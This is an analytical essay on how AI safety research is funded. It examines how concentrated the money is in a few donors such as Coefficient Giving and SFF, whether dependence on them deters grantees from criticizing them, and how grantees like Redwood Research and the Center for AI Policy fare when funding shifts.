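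David Sacks attacks the same donors from the other side. In the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports that he accuses them of manufacturing public distrust of AI. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He also cites Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organizations and concluded that they were a top-down movement.

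The poll is poor evidence of propaganda, because China and the United States differ in media, politics and recent experience of economic growth. A better comparison would be with other rich democracies where these donors have spent little. If people there are just as wary, the donors are probably not the main reason. Sacks is also a venture capitalist who opposes regulating AI, so he has an interest in discrediting those who want it.

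Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which the donors don't emphasize. If he is right, a campaign about extinction has mostly failed to persuade the public, whose concerns are closer to those of the ethics researchers. But he cited no survey, and warnings about extinction could still make people more suspicious of AI in general. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

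### How much the funders disagree

Some disagreements among funders are serious. Jaan Tallinn wants SFF's money to help restrict AI, while Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio focuses more on beneficial uses and on accelerating AI capabilities. Someone who cares only about human survival might consider Macroscopic's work on AI welfare secondary. Muehlhauser says that even Coefficient's AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough and have never decided by majority vote.

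Campos and Schiff describe an old dispute over whether OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger from AI or add to it. Critics say Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's safety work. People who all fear catastrophe can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same grant.

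This variety matters less when funders are weighted by how much they give. SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences together expect to provide about 10% of the 13 funders' total for 2026, compared with Coefficient's 54%. A researcher whose idea appeals only to those three has real alternatives to Coefficient, but they have much less money to give.

Funders sometimes pay people who reject their views. Schmidt Sciences supported work by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh that argued for a broader field. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long criticism of the insularity of Coefficient's grantees and their donors. Open Philanthropy also helped sustain MIRI, although its leaders were less pessimistic about AI safety than MIRI was.

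MIRI is the most informative of these cases, because funding a rival research agenda is a bigger concession than tolerating a critical article. But the case is old, and Good Ventures has since withdrawn from parts of the community around MIRI. Researchers could check more systematically by using Coefficient's public grant lists to identify grantees whose published views on the danger, or on how to reduce it, contradict Coefficient's own. They could then measure what share of the money these grantees receive and whether it is rising or falling.

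## Judging whether dependence on a funder silences critics

Some people in AI safety have kept criticism to themselves, or urged colleagues to, because they thought they could lose a grant over it. There is much less evidence that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, punishes its critics. These findings are compatible, because grantees act on what they expect a funder to do, and the funder may not know what they expect. The best-documented case of someone losing a grant over public statements involves a smaller funder, SFF, and it isn't clear that those statements criticized SFF.

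### How silence can arise without a threat

Suppose the director of a laboratory is deciding whether to publish a criticism of its main funder. The expected cost to the laboratory is roughly:

p × G × (1 − r)

The expected cost to a laboratory of criticizing its funder is the chance that the criticism will lose it the grant, multiplied by the amount of the grant that other funders would not replace. If the grant is $3 million, the laboratory's director puts the chance at 2%, and other funders would replace a fifth of the money, the expected cost is $48,000. If they would replace nine tenths, it falls to $6,000. Even a 2% risk may be enough to keep the director quiet, because most of the benefit of the criticism goes to other people in the field.

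Concentrated funding lowers r, so the same fear of retaliation carries a larger expected loss. The formula doesn't include the funder's real intentions, so a funder who would never retaliate gets the same silence as one who would if grantees can't tell them apart.

Grantees often have little information about how funders make decisions. Manifund reports that Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. An organization that criticizes a funder and later hears nothing about its application cannot know whether the two are connected. Ben Pace, Oliver Habryka's colleague at Lightcone, has complained that funders' decisions are opaque. SFF publishes the names of most of its recommenders, but three of the twelve in 2025 chose to remain anonymous. Anonymity protects them from pressure by applicants, but it also means an applicant can't be sure whom an article might offend.

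If the program officer who championed a grant at Coefficient loses interest, senior staff may never hear a case for renewing it. A grantee can therefore believe that Coefficient as a whole welcomes criticism and still worry about annoying that officer.

Unfounded fear of criticizing a funder is slow to fade, because if nobody does it, nobody finds out that it would have been safe. The critics who do speak tend to be those who worry least or depend least on the money. In early 2023, a member of LessWrong's staff reported repeatedly hearing that people were afraid to annoy an important funder. The writer thought they overestimated the danger and should speak up even if it hurt them, but also admitted to having an unusually good fallback, as an experienced software engineer who could return to industry. A researcher without that option would lose more if a funder turned them down.

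Habryka thinks the pressure also affects Open Philanthropy's staff, who advised Good Ventures and needed to stay on good terms with it. Because long disagreements strain any relationship, Habryka expected the staff's estimates of a project's value to be least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation. This is a guess about other people's thinking, but one could test it by checking whether former staff rate such projects higher than current staff do.

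### What Cremer and Kemp reported

At the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released a paper arguing that one school of thought, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated research on existential risk. In a post about the paper's reception, they wrote that some colleagues had called the criticism invalid because the community was already diverse and welcomed dissent. Cremer and Kemp said the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions.

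Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted. In the discussion that followed, one of them added that they had asked the scholars for evidence and found the answers unconvincing. That author's dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that the fears were wrong. The pair did not name the scholars, to protect the scholars' privacy, so nobody else could ask them what they had meant.

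The most detailed reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who disclosed that they were about to start work at Open Philanthropy. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and had steadily received Open Philanthropy grants, so the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end its funding. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose.

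This addresses the fear that an institute would lose its funding, but a researcher might also worry about a personal grant, a later job elsewhere, or an institution's chances of getting its first grant. None of those losses would appear as a cut in a grants database.

The commenter also argued that years of accusations had produced no "smoking gun." One writer had spent months collecting reports of censorship in effective altruism but, in the commenter's view, had found only a Facebook post that a moderator deleted in 2013. The commenter had heard many private conversations among leaders and large funders, and couldn't imagine them dropping a group over a well-argued critique.

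The lack of a documented case of retaliation proves more if many grantees have openly criticized the funder. Suppose a funder cut off one in five of the grantees who did so. If ten grantees criticized it, there would still be an 11% chance that none of them lost funding (0.8^10). If thirty did, the chance would be about 0.1%. Nobody has published a count of grantees who openly criticized Open Philanthropy and then applied for renewal. A funder can also decline to renew a grant without giving a reason, so some cases might never be documented.

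The most useful point in the exchange is probably one author's observation that Open Philanthropy might behave well while researchers further down the hierarchy acted as if it would not. The people who raised the fears had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding, so their guess about the funder mattered even if it was wrong.

Much criticism can go unpublished when several people each hold back a little of it. If a junior researcher drops one critical draft in five, and the supervisor and then the head of the institute each discourage one in five of those that reach them, only 51% of the drafts get published, and the funder never sees the rest. A promise from the funder not to retaliate would help only if the supervisor and the head of the institute believed it.

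An anonymous commenter offered another explanation through an invented story about a global health charity. In the story, a director thinks a researcher's paper is poor but avoids saying so by warning that it will upset the funders. The commenter gave no evidence that this had happened to Cremer or Kemp, and another participant attacked the story as an insult to a named researcher. But managers do sometimes blame absent people for their own decisions, so a warning about funders does not always mean that anyone fears them.

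The participant who objected also refused to post under their real name, saying that others in the discussion might damage their reputation. Having more funders would do little to reduce this fear of colleagues.

### Smaller signs of caution

In a clearer example of someone losing an opportunity over an opinion, a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority, applied for a job at a prominent longtermist organization. It immediately rejected the application and said the reason was that the applicant did not accept longtermism. The applicant had explained those doubts in an essay that effective altruism's introductory handbook now includes as a critical reading.

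The applicant thought the organization had behaved professionally, and was glad to know the reason. But the applicant had once considered people irrational for fearing that criticism would cost them opportunities, and the experience changed the applicant's mind. An employer can reasonably want staff who share its purpose. It would be harder to justify rejecting someone over the same essay if they wanted to find security flaws in AI models, because that work doesn't depend on longtermism.

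Another organization received $200,000 through SFF's quick grants in the winter of 2022–23, while it was negotiating with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the budgets under discussion, minus the $200,000. Even with SFF's grant, the organization had no more than the lower budget, though Open Philanthropy had broken no promise. The person who told this story asked to stay anonymous.

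There may have been private reasons for the request for anonymity. But the complaint is mild and concerns only how two grants were combined. If someone involved would make it only anonymously, others may well be keeping quiet about more serious problems.

### Criticizing companies and criticizing the funder

Around the start of 2025, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to correct what he considered misconceptions about its grants. He said that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people highly critical of it. He also posted 32 links, collected by a colleague, to show that its staff and grantees often criticized the leading AI companies.

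Two of the links were mistakes, because they led to journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had not funded. Another 28 led to posts from 16 accounts, including six posts by Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI. The last two led to an index for which several grantees had graded companies' safety practices, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public about risks.

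The list is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did not stop people from criticizing AI companies. It includes Stephen Casper's critique of Anthropic's interpretability research, which is stronger evidence than criticism of OpenAI because Good Ventures reportedly owns Anthropic shares. But Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, and it can't show how many grantees wanted to criticize a company and decided against it.

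It is also weak evidence of whether grantees feel free to criticize Open Philanthropy. A funder that worries about AI has no obvious reason to mind when its grantees call OpenAI reckless, and may be pleased. It has more to lose when a grantee argues that the funder's beliefs about AI are wrong, and its staff may take it personally when a grantee accuses them of treating people badly.

People who reject some of the field's common beliefs do get money, and occasionally help decide who gets it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh recommenders for its Fairness Track in 2025, although they have argued against equating AI safety with existential risk. It also chose the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of centralized funding, for its Freedom Track. These choices suggest that SFF tolerates disagreement about the field, but they are weaker evidence that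 it tolerates criticism of its donors.

Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy would work with its critics, but thought this was much less true of Good Ventures. His best guess was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could affect whether Open Philanthropy could get a grant approved, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy itself would also matter, but much less.

Habryka's history is evidence on both sides. After Lightcone lost its Good Ventures funding, he kept publicly criticizing Good Ventures and Moskovitz, yet Moskovitz later gave money through Habryka's Lightcone Commons. A donor determined to punish critics would probably not have done that. But a smaller organization might not survive two years of waiting to see how its donor felt.

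The timing of criticism may also matter. Habryka and Jason Green-Lowe both made detailed public complaints in 2025, after funders had already turned their organizations away. If dependence keeps people quiet, criticism should come disproportionately from people who no longer expect funding. But people who have been turned away also have more reason to be angry, so either dependence or anger could explain the timing.

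### The withdrawn grant to John Wentworth

On 30 September 2026, SFF announced its main-round recommendations, including a grant to John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment. Three days later it publicly withdrew that recommendation. Manifund quotes SFF as saying it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a quick grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

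That explanation does not identify the statements or describe them as criticism of SFF. The withdrawal shows that someone can lose an SFF grant over public statements, but a donor who objects to a grantee's statements on another subject may still be willing to fund its own critics. Whether SFF was right depends largely on what Wentworth said, since a threat against a person would easily justify withdrawal but an unpopular opinion about AI policy would not.

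The wording could make other grantees cautious in either case. "Contrary to the values of SFF" could cover almost anything, so a researcher who hasn't studied the case can't tell which opinions are safe. SFF did at least act openly and give a reason. If it had quietly left Wentworth out of the next round, other grantees would have had less to fear, but they also would have had less of a basis for objecting.

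Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant process, has said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

The first part of the rule is fairly clear and easy to defend, but the second requires much more judgment. Suppose a group plans an advertisement accusing AI executives of gambling with everyone's lives. Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would call the accusation a plain description, while an executive might call it incitement. A strict reading of the rule could also discourage the loud public warnings that Muehlhauser has called for.

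SFF's process changed during the 2026 round, which adds to the uncertainty. Its operators declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended, and asked nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. An applicant who had criticized one of those organizations might reasonably have wondered whether SFF would ask that organization about the application.

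### Where a donor's freedom ends

Nobody has a right to a donor's money, and donors who had to pay for speech they found repugnant might stop giving. In the discussion with Muehlhauser, one participant rightly said that people should not normally blame donors for refusing work that conflicts with their values, but that a funder as important as Good Ventures owes the field a clear account of what it refuses. Someone who learns that a niche has no funding might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it.

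American government grants offer a comparison, because some of their conditions are in writing. In *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, the software developer Willison describes how the Python Software Foundation turned down money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2025. The grant would have paid for work on the security of software written in Python, a widely used programming language. But the foundation would have had to affirm that it ran no programs promoting diversity, equity and inclusion, or "discriminatory equity ideology", in violation of federal anti-discrimination laws. The condition applied to everything the foundation did, not just the security work. The $1.5 million it gave up was more than a quarter of its annual budget, which was under $6 million.

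The Python foundation could read the condition before deciding, but researchers whose grants are terminated midway have no such choice. Crease recounts in *Robert P Crease* that in April 2025 the NSF terminated his grant for studying relations between laboratories and their neighbors, because the project seemed to conflict with President Trump's priorities. The agency later reinstated the grant, but other researchers had already seen that a project's subject could end its funding without warning.

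A private donor has more freedom than a government agency, which must answer to people of every political view. But the two cases suggest some limits that a private funder could accept without losing control of its money. It could limit its conditions to the funded work, with exceptions for conduct such as advocating violence. It could publish those conditions before people apply, and pay what it has promised unless a grantee breaks them. When an applicant has criticized an individual grantmaker, one of that grantmaker's colleagues could handle the application.

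Such limits matter more when a funder provides a larger share of the field's money. SFF expects to provide about 3.5% of the 2026 giving by the 13 funders that Manifund profiles, so most researchers it rejects can apply elsewhere. But its donors overlap with those of Lightcone Commons and Coefficient, and the three organizations together make up 60% of the expected total. There is no sign that they share a list of unwelcome people, and each has different staff judging applications. Still, a researcher who has offended one of these donors would have good reason to wonder whether the other two organizations will consider an application fairly.

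### How to test for a chilling effect

The most direct test would be a survey of grantees, run by an outside body that takes no money from these funders. It should ask whether respondents have dropped or softened a public criticism in the past two years because of how a funder might react. Asking whether they feel free to speak would invite vague answers. The survey should ask separately about fear of colleagues and employers, since having more funders would not solve those problems.

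Anonymity may not be enough to get honest answers. One former funder has said that honest feedback is hard to get even anonymously, and in a small field a job title and a research topic can identify someone. Randomized response gives respondents more protection. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission.

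Researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If nobody had withheld criticism, about 50% of respondents would answer "yes" because of the coin. If 60% do, the extra 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of all respondents have withheld criticism. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, and even with 1,000 it would be about 6.

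Researchers in a field with many funders should be asked the same questions. If they withhold criticism as often as AI safety researchers do, the cause is probably dependence on grants in general, and splitting up AI safety's largest funder would do little to encourage criticism.

Researchers could also compare what people publish before and after they receive a large grant. Suppose 100 new Coefficient grantees published 20 criticisms of Coefficient in the two years before their grants and 8 in the two years after, while 100 similar people with other funders published 20 and then 18 over the same periods. The number of criticisms fell by 12 in the first group and by 2 in the second, which suggests that the grants account for a fall of about 10.

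Even if grantees criticized their funder less after receiving a grant, that would not prove they were afraid. They may have come to like the staff, changed their minds, or started raising complaints in private now that somebody listens. It would help to count the same people's criticism of AI companies. If that fell just as much, they may have become too busy to write. Narrowly rejected applicants would make a worse comparison group than they do in most studies of grants, because the rejection itself might provoke criticism.

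Coefficient could test for retaliation without waiting for complaints by letting an outside auditor compare renewal rates for grantees who had publicly criticized it with those for similar grantees who had not. The auditor would need Coefficient's internal records to find grants that staff had considered and quietly dropped. If the audit found no sign of retaliation, supervisors who worry about it would have better evidence than the funder's own assurance.

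People in the 2021 discussion also suggested that funders promise to consider their critics on equal terms, or set aside a fixed share of each area's budget for work that challenges that area. The promise would be easy to make, but grantees couldn't check whether funders kept it without something like the audit. Setting aside money would produce more criticism, but the funder would still choose its own critics unless it let someone else award the grants.

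## Testing what happens to a grantee when its main donor leaves

An organization that loses its main donor has to find another, shrink or close. To judge which is likely, an observer needs to know the main donor's share of its income, how long that donor has promised to keep paying, how long the organization's reserves would last after that, and whether anyone else could become its majority funder.

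The runway calculation should include whatever income would remain:

runway in months = 12 × reserves / (yearly spending − remaining yearly income)

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year, gets $7 million of that from one foundation, and has $3.5 million in reserve. If the foundation leaves and the other donors stay, the reserve covers the gap for six months. If the foundation's last grant still has a year to run, the laboratory has 18 months to find a replacement. If the laboratory also cuts spending to $6 million a year on the day the foundation stops paying, the gap shrinks to $3 million a year and the reserve lasts 14 months.

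### Redwood Research's tax filings

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites Redwood Research as an example of fragility because its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Those figures match the tax data in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.90 | 2.34 | 11.56 |
| 2022 | 12.05 | 12.76 | 10.85 |
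| 2023 | 10.04 | 12.59 | 8.30 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 2.92 | 6.50 |

Redwood's net assets would have lasted about 27 months at its 2024 rate of spending with no new income. This is probably a slight overestimate, since net assets can include equipment and other assets that can't be used to pay salaries.

A grantee's revenue can fall to almost nothing even if no donor has left. Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. A laboratory that spends $4 million a year and receives a three-year grant of $12 million may therefore report $12 million in revenue the first year and none in the next two, while its work continues as planned.

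Redwood's records fit this pattern. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended an 18-month, $10.7 million grant to Redwood. Redwood reported $11.97 million in contributions for that year, almost exactly the sum of this grant and the nearly $1.3 million SFF had given it by the summer. So it probably recorded the whole grant in 2022, although the money was meant to last until early 2024. Over the four years in the table, Redwood's revenue averaged $9.0 million a year and its expenses $7.7 million.

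*Who Funds the Watchdogs* is also misleading about how quickly Redwood used up its assets. Redwood's total assets fell from $12.0 million to $6.6 million in one year, not the two years the article reports. But its liabilities also fell by $3.6 million that year, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million.

Redwood was more exposed than a 27-month runway suggests. At the end of 2023 it had enough money for eight months at that year's rate of spending, and it reached 27 months by cutting spending 77%. Some of the missing costs may have moved to another organization. Redwood's 2022 filing lists a head of operations for Constellation, a shared workspace, and in 2023 a related organization also paid some of Redwood's managers. But Redwood also lost researchers, including four of its best-paid technical staff between June and November 2023. It still received $9.4 million in contributions that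 year, so it began shrinking before the income stopped. The filings don't show whether Redwood chose to become smaller or expected to have less money.

Open Philanthropy was Redwood's largest donor. It recommended $9.42 million in four grants in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022, and $5.3 million in 2023. These grants total about 72% of the contributions Redwood reported for those years, although the grants and the filings may not match exactly.

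Open Philanthropy and Redwood also shared people. Holden Karnofsky was an officer or director of Redwood until November 2023, and for a time he handled Open Philanthropy's grants to it. Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking, was on Redwood's board until August 2024. A grantee with such ties may hear early that a donor is losing interest, but other donors may assume that the main donor will keep funding it.

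The main donor later returned with much more money. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient announced a two-year grant of more than $70 million, which appears to be separate. It is unclear from either source whether the second grant includes unspent money from the first, so the combined commitment could range from just over $70 million to more than $106 million.

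The new grant makes Redwood's funding more secure for two years but its main donor harder to replace afterwards. When Redwood was its 2024 size, another donor could have become its majority funder with about $1.5 million a year. If Redwood now spends $35 million a year, a new majority funder would have to give more than $17.5 million a year. That is more than the largest grants Manifund lists for Macroscopic, which go up to $15 million, and more than a quarter of what SFF expects to give in total in 2026. Longview might find donors for a grant that large. The OpenAI Foundation could also afford it, but it appoints the board of OpenAI, whose agents Redwood helped investigate.

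Other grantees are growing in the same way. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and starts new organizations, has $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. If it succeeds, it will have a much larger payroll to cover when the grant ends.

### Several funders can still mean one donor

An organization with many supporters may still be unable to survive losing one of them. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from supporters that included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF as principal funders. But according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies Coefficient's grant records, $28.7 million of this came from a single Coefficient grant.

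Coefficient's grant is up to 96% of the total, depending on how far the total exceeded $30 million. Its share in any one year may be lower, because the grant is spread over three years. If all the other commitments paid out in the first year, they would come to about $1.3 million, and Coefficient's $9.6 million would still be 88% of that year's funding. FAR.AI has three years to find more donors, and funders who already know its work should be easier to persuade than new ones. But to replace Coefficient, those funders would have to increase their support several times over.

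The Center for AI Safety was less dependent on its main donor. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. If Open Philanthropy left, the remaining donors would have to almost double their giving to maintain the budget, which would be difficult but conceivable.

### Two organizations that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Jason Green-Lowe's advocacy group in Washington, developed proposals for AI legislation, met congressional staff, sought press coverage and tried to build public support. In June 2025 Green-Lowe announced that it could no longer pay any staff and had ceased operations. The legal entity and the website remained.

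All five large institutional funders that Green-Lowe approached had declined to support CAIP. Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It admired CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed but still not strong enough. Open Philanthropy also had an especially high bar for this kind of nonprofit, which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. It added that the field now had several good advocacy groups but too few donors to pay for them all.

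The other funders gave CAIP less explanation. Longview praised the work but preferred other projects. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024. One of SFF's recommenders thought other policy groups were better, and another admitted relying mainly on the opinions of people in Washington. Macroscopic consulted its advisers and declined without giving a reason.

Green-Lowe's main complaint is that no funder had told CAIP what results it expected for about $2 million, such as how many bills the group should influence or how many meetings it should hold. He thinks that if he had known in 2023, he might have refused the job as impossible or directed the staff towards different goals. The complaint is reasonable even if the funders were right about CAIP, because a clear early rejection would have saved donors some of that money and let the staff find other work sooner.

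CAIP's closure is weak evidence about what happens when a dominant donor leaves, because Open Philanthropy had turned the group down and was not withdrawing from a long commitment. It does show that a group can have several funders to approach and still close. If each of the five funders had decided independently, with a 40% chance of saying yes, the chance of all five refusing would have been only about 8% (0.6⁵). But funders who consult the same people in Washington do not decide independently. CAIP's work may also have been weaker than its competitors', in which case we would expect five well-informed funders to refuse.

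A longer runway might have given CAIP another chance. Longview expected to have no donors for CAIP until about the end of 2025, but was willing to consider it again if it survived. CAIP had closed by then. Green-Lowe suggested that a short-staffed funder could keep paying a grantee at its existing level until it had time for a proper review. This would cost little for a group of CAIP's size, but a funder that did it for every grantee would spend a lot on organizations it later dropped.

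Coordinal Research, which built software tools for AI safety researchers, asked Coefficient for $1 million and got nothing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a May 2026 postmortem in which Coordinal's founder described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Decisions took six months, with no contact during the wait, while the founder lived on personal savings. The founder concluded that these pressures lead the field to produce too little of the work it most needs.

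The length of the application cycle matters as much as the number of funders. An organization with seven months of runway can complete one six-month application, and one with 13 months can complete two. If each application had an independent 30% chance of success, a second would raise the overall chance from 30% to 51%. Applying twice to the same funder helps much less, because the funder may reject the second application for the same reason as the first.

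Coordinal also had to compete with the leading AI companies, which released features similar to its tools. A second large funder might have kept the organization going for longer but could not have prevented this competition. Coefficient's reasons for the refusal aren't public. If its staff foresaw that the tools would soon be obsolete, they were right to decline. A rejected tool that researchers still needed a year later, and that no company had built, would better support the founder's complaint.

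### The FTX shock

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the only time the field has suddenly lost one of its largest funders. Open Philanthropy made emergency grants to groups that had lost FTX money, and Cotra, who had just become a grantmaker, worked on them full time until about the end of January 2023. She began hiring more staff only after that, so the emergency grants delayed other work. SFF also gave far more in 2023 than in 2022. Even so, the main funders' total fell by nearly a third, and nobody has published a count of the projects that closed or shrank. The emergency grants depended on the largest funder still giving. If Coefficient left, the other 12 funders in Manifund's table would have to more than double the $852 million they expect to give in 2026 to replace its grants.

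### Does more varied income help nonprofits survive?

Research on nonprofits in general finds advantages to both diversified and concentrated income. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) used American tax data and found that organizations with a more even mix of income had steadier revenue. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that organizations with more concentrated income grew faster. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined 40 studies and found that diversification helped only a little.

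These findings are compatible. A nonprofit that relies on one funding source can expand quickly because it needs fewer fundraisers and only has to satisfy one set of requirements, but it loses more if that funding ends. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), Foster and Fine studied American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had grown that large by raising the bulk of their money from one type of source, such as government or corporations. But Foster and Fine studied only organizations that had succeeded, so they could not tell how many others had tried the same approach and closed.

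Most of this research measures concentration across the types of income listed in tax filings, such as contributions, fees and investment returns, rather than dependence on one donor. Redwood got 99.4% of its 2022 revenue from contributions, which gives an HHI of nearly 9,900 whether the money came from one donor or fifty. The studies are better evidence on whether an AI safety group should start charging for its services than on whether it should look for a second foundation.

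It is also hard to tell whether varied income helps nonprofits survive, because older nonprofits might have more varied income simply from having had longer to find donors. AI safety funders could get better evidence by recording each grantee's reserves and the share of its income that comes from its largest donor now, then checking which grantees were still operating two years after a main donor left. The funders would need to account for donors who left because a grantee was already failing.

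### METR's independence from one donor

METR chose not to rely on a single donor, which gave it some protection against losing any one of them. Donors can encourage other grantees to do the same by capping their own share of a grantee's income. The protection is weaker if the donors' fortunes all depend on the same AI companies, as they might for some of the funders Chen worries about.

The choice meant that METR had to cover its growing computing costs without the field's largest funder, and raising money from many donors takes staff time. Coefficient estimates that applying to it takes 20 hours. At that rate, ten successful applications would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work, not counting rejected applications or progress reports. A large organization can hire someone to do this, but a team of three has to take the time from its research.

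METR depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and more donors can't change that. Nor can METR build up a reserve of access, as it can with money in case a donor leaves. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR acknowledges that no law obliges companies to grant access, and a harsh report could make a company less willing to grant it again.

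## Weighing the case for a few expert funders

The main argument for leaving most of the money with a few expert funders is that few people can judge AI safety research well, and those who can may do more good by designing projects and recruiting founders than by waiting for applications. The funders can point to real successes, though they picked the examples themselves. Their evidence supports the value of skilled grantmakers much more strongly than it supports having them all work for the same organization.

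### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky made the original case in 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should accept many failures to get them. He called this hits-based giving. On this view, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 deaths on average. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

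Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation, whose crop research many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. The pill was highly controversial at the time, and a funder that demands strong evidence or expert agreement before every grant would probably not have supported the research.

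Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. He argued that a compromise among many people is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary.

Committees can reject good ideas because they require several people to agree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models this by comparing organizations in which any one person can approve a project with organizations in which everyone must. If each person independently recognizes a good project 40% of the time, it gets through 16% of the time when two people must approve it and 6.4% when three must. Requiring agreement also stops more bad projects. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tests the theory on more than 150,000 decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement among managers missed more good shares and bought fewer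 bad ones.

This supports having few people decide each grant, which is possible with one funder or with twenty. Karnofsky said he would rather live in a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them than one where everyone has to agree first. He also advised funders to hesitate before funding work that suits another funder. McCormick was a rich individual who backed one unpopular project, and several donors like her would fit his argument as well as one large foundation does.

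The case for a large funder must therefore rest on other advantages. One is specialization, since an organization with dozens of grantmakers can employ experts in different fields, such as interpretability and information security. A large funder can also offer a founder enough money to leave a good job for a project that doesn't exist yet.

A single funder also avoids duplicated grants. If a laboratory needs $3 million and two funders each give it the full amount without telling each other, it has an extra $3 million that another laboratory could have used. But the surplus lets the first laboratory operate for longer, and the funders could easily prevent the mistake by checking with each other first. Separate funders can coordinate when they want to. Open Philanthropy, for example, subtracted SFF's $200,000 from one of its own grants.

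### What the grantmakers report

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide were working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. If 30 to 60 people direct the $1.85 billion that Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for $31–62 million on average.

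Hazell worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years. He says he regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough to fund get rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Grantmakers can also improve the proposals they do evaluate by asking for a more ambitious budget, suggesting an extra hire, or making the second half of a grant depend on the results of the first.

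In one example from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), a researcher named Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something new. They founded Theorem, which develops tools for proving that software behaves as intended, and the startup program Y Combinator accepted it. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Theorem's later success with investors shows that the founders could build a company, but it does not yet show that the company has made AI safer.

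A colleague wrote that without Mendel, Coefficient's grants for theory and interpretability would have been fewer and less useful. Mendel wrote better calls for proposals in those areas, evaluated the replies faster, and was more comfortable defending unusual grants. The colleague thought Coefficient was probably neglecting other areas of similar size because it lacked specialists in them.

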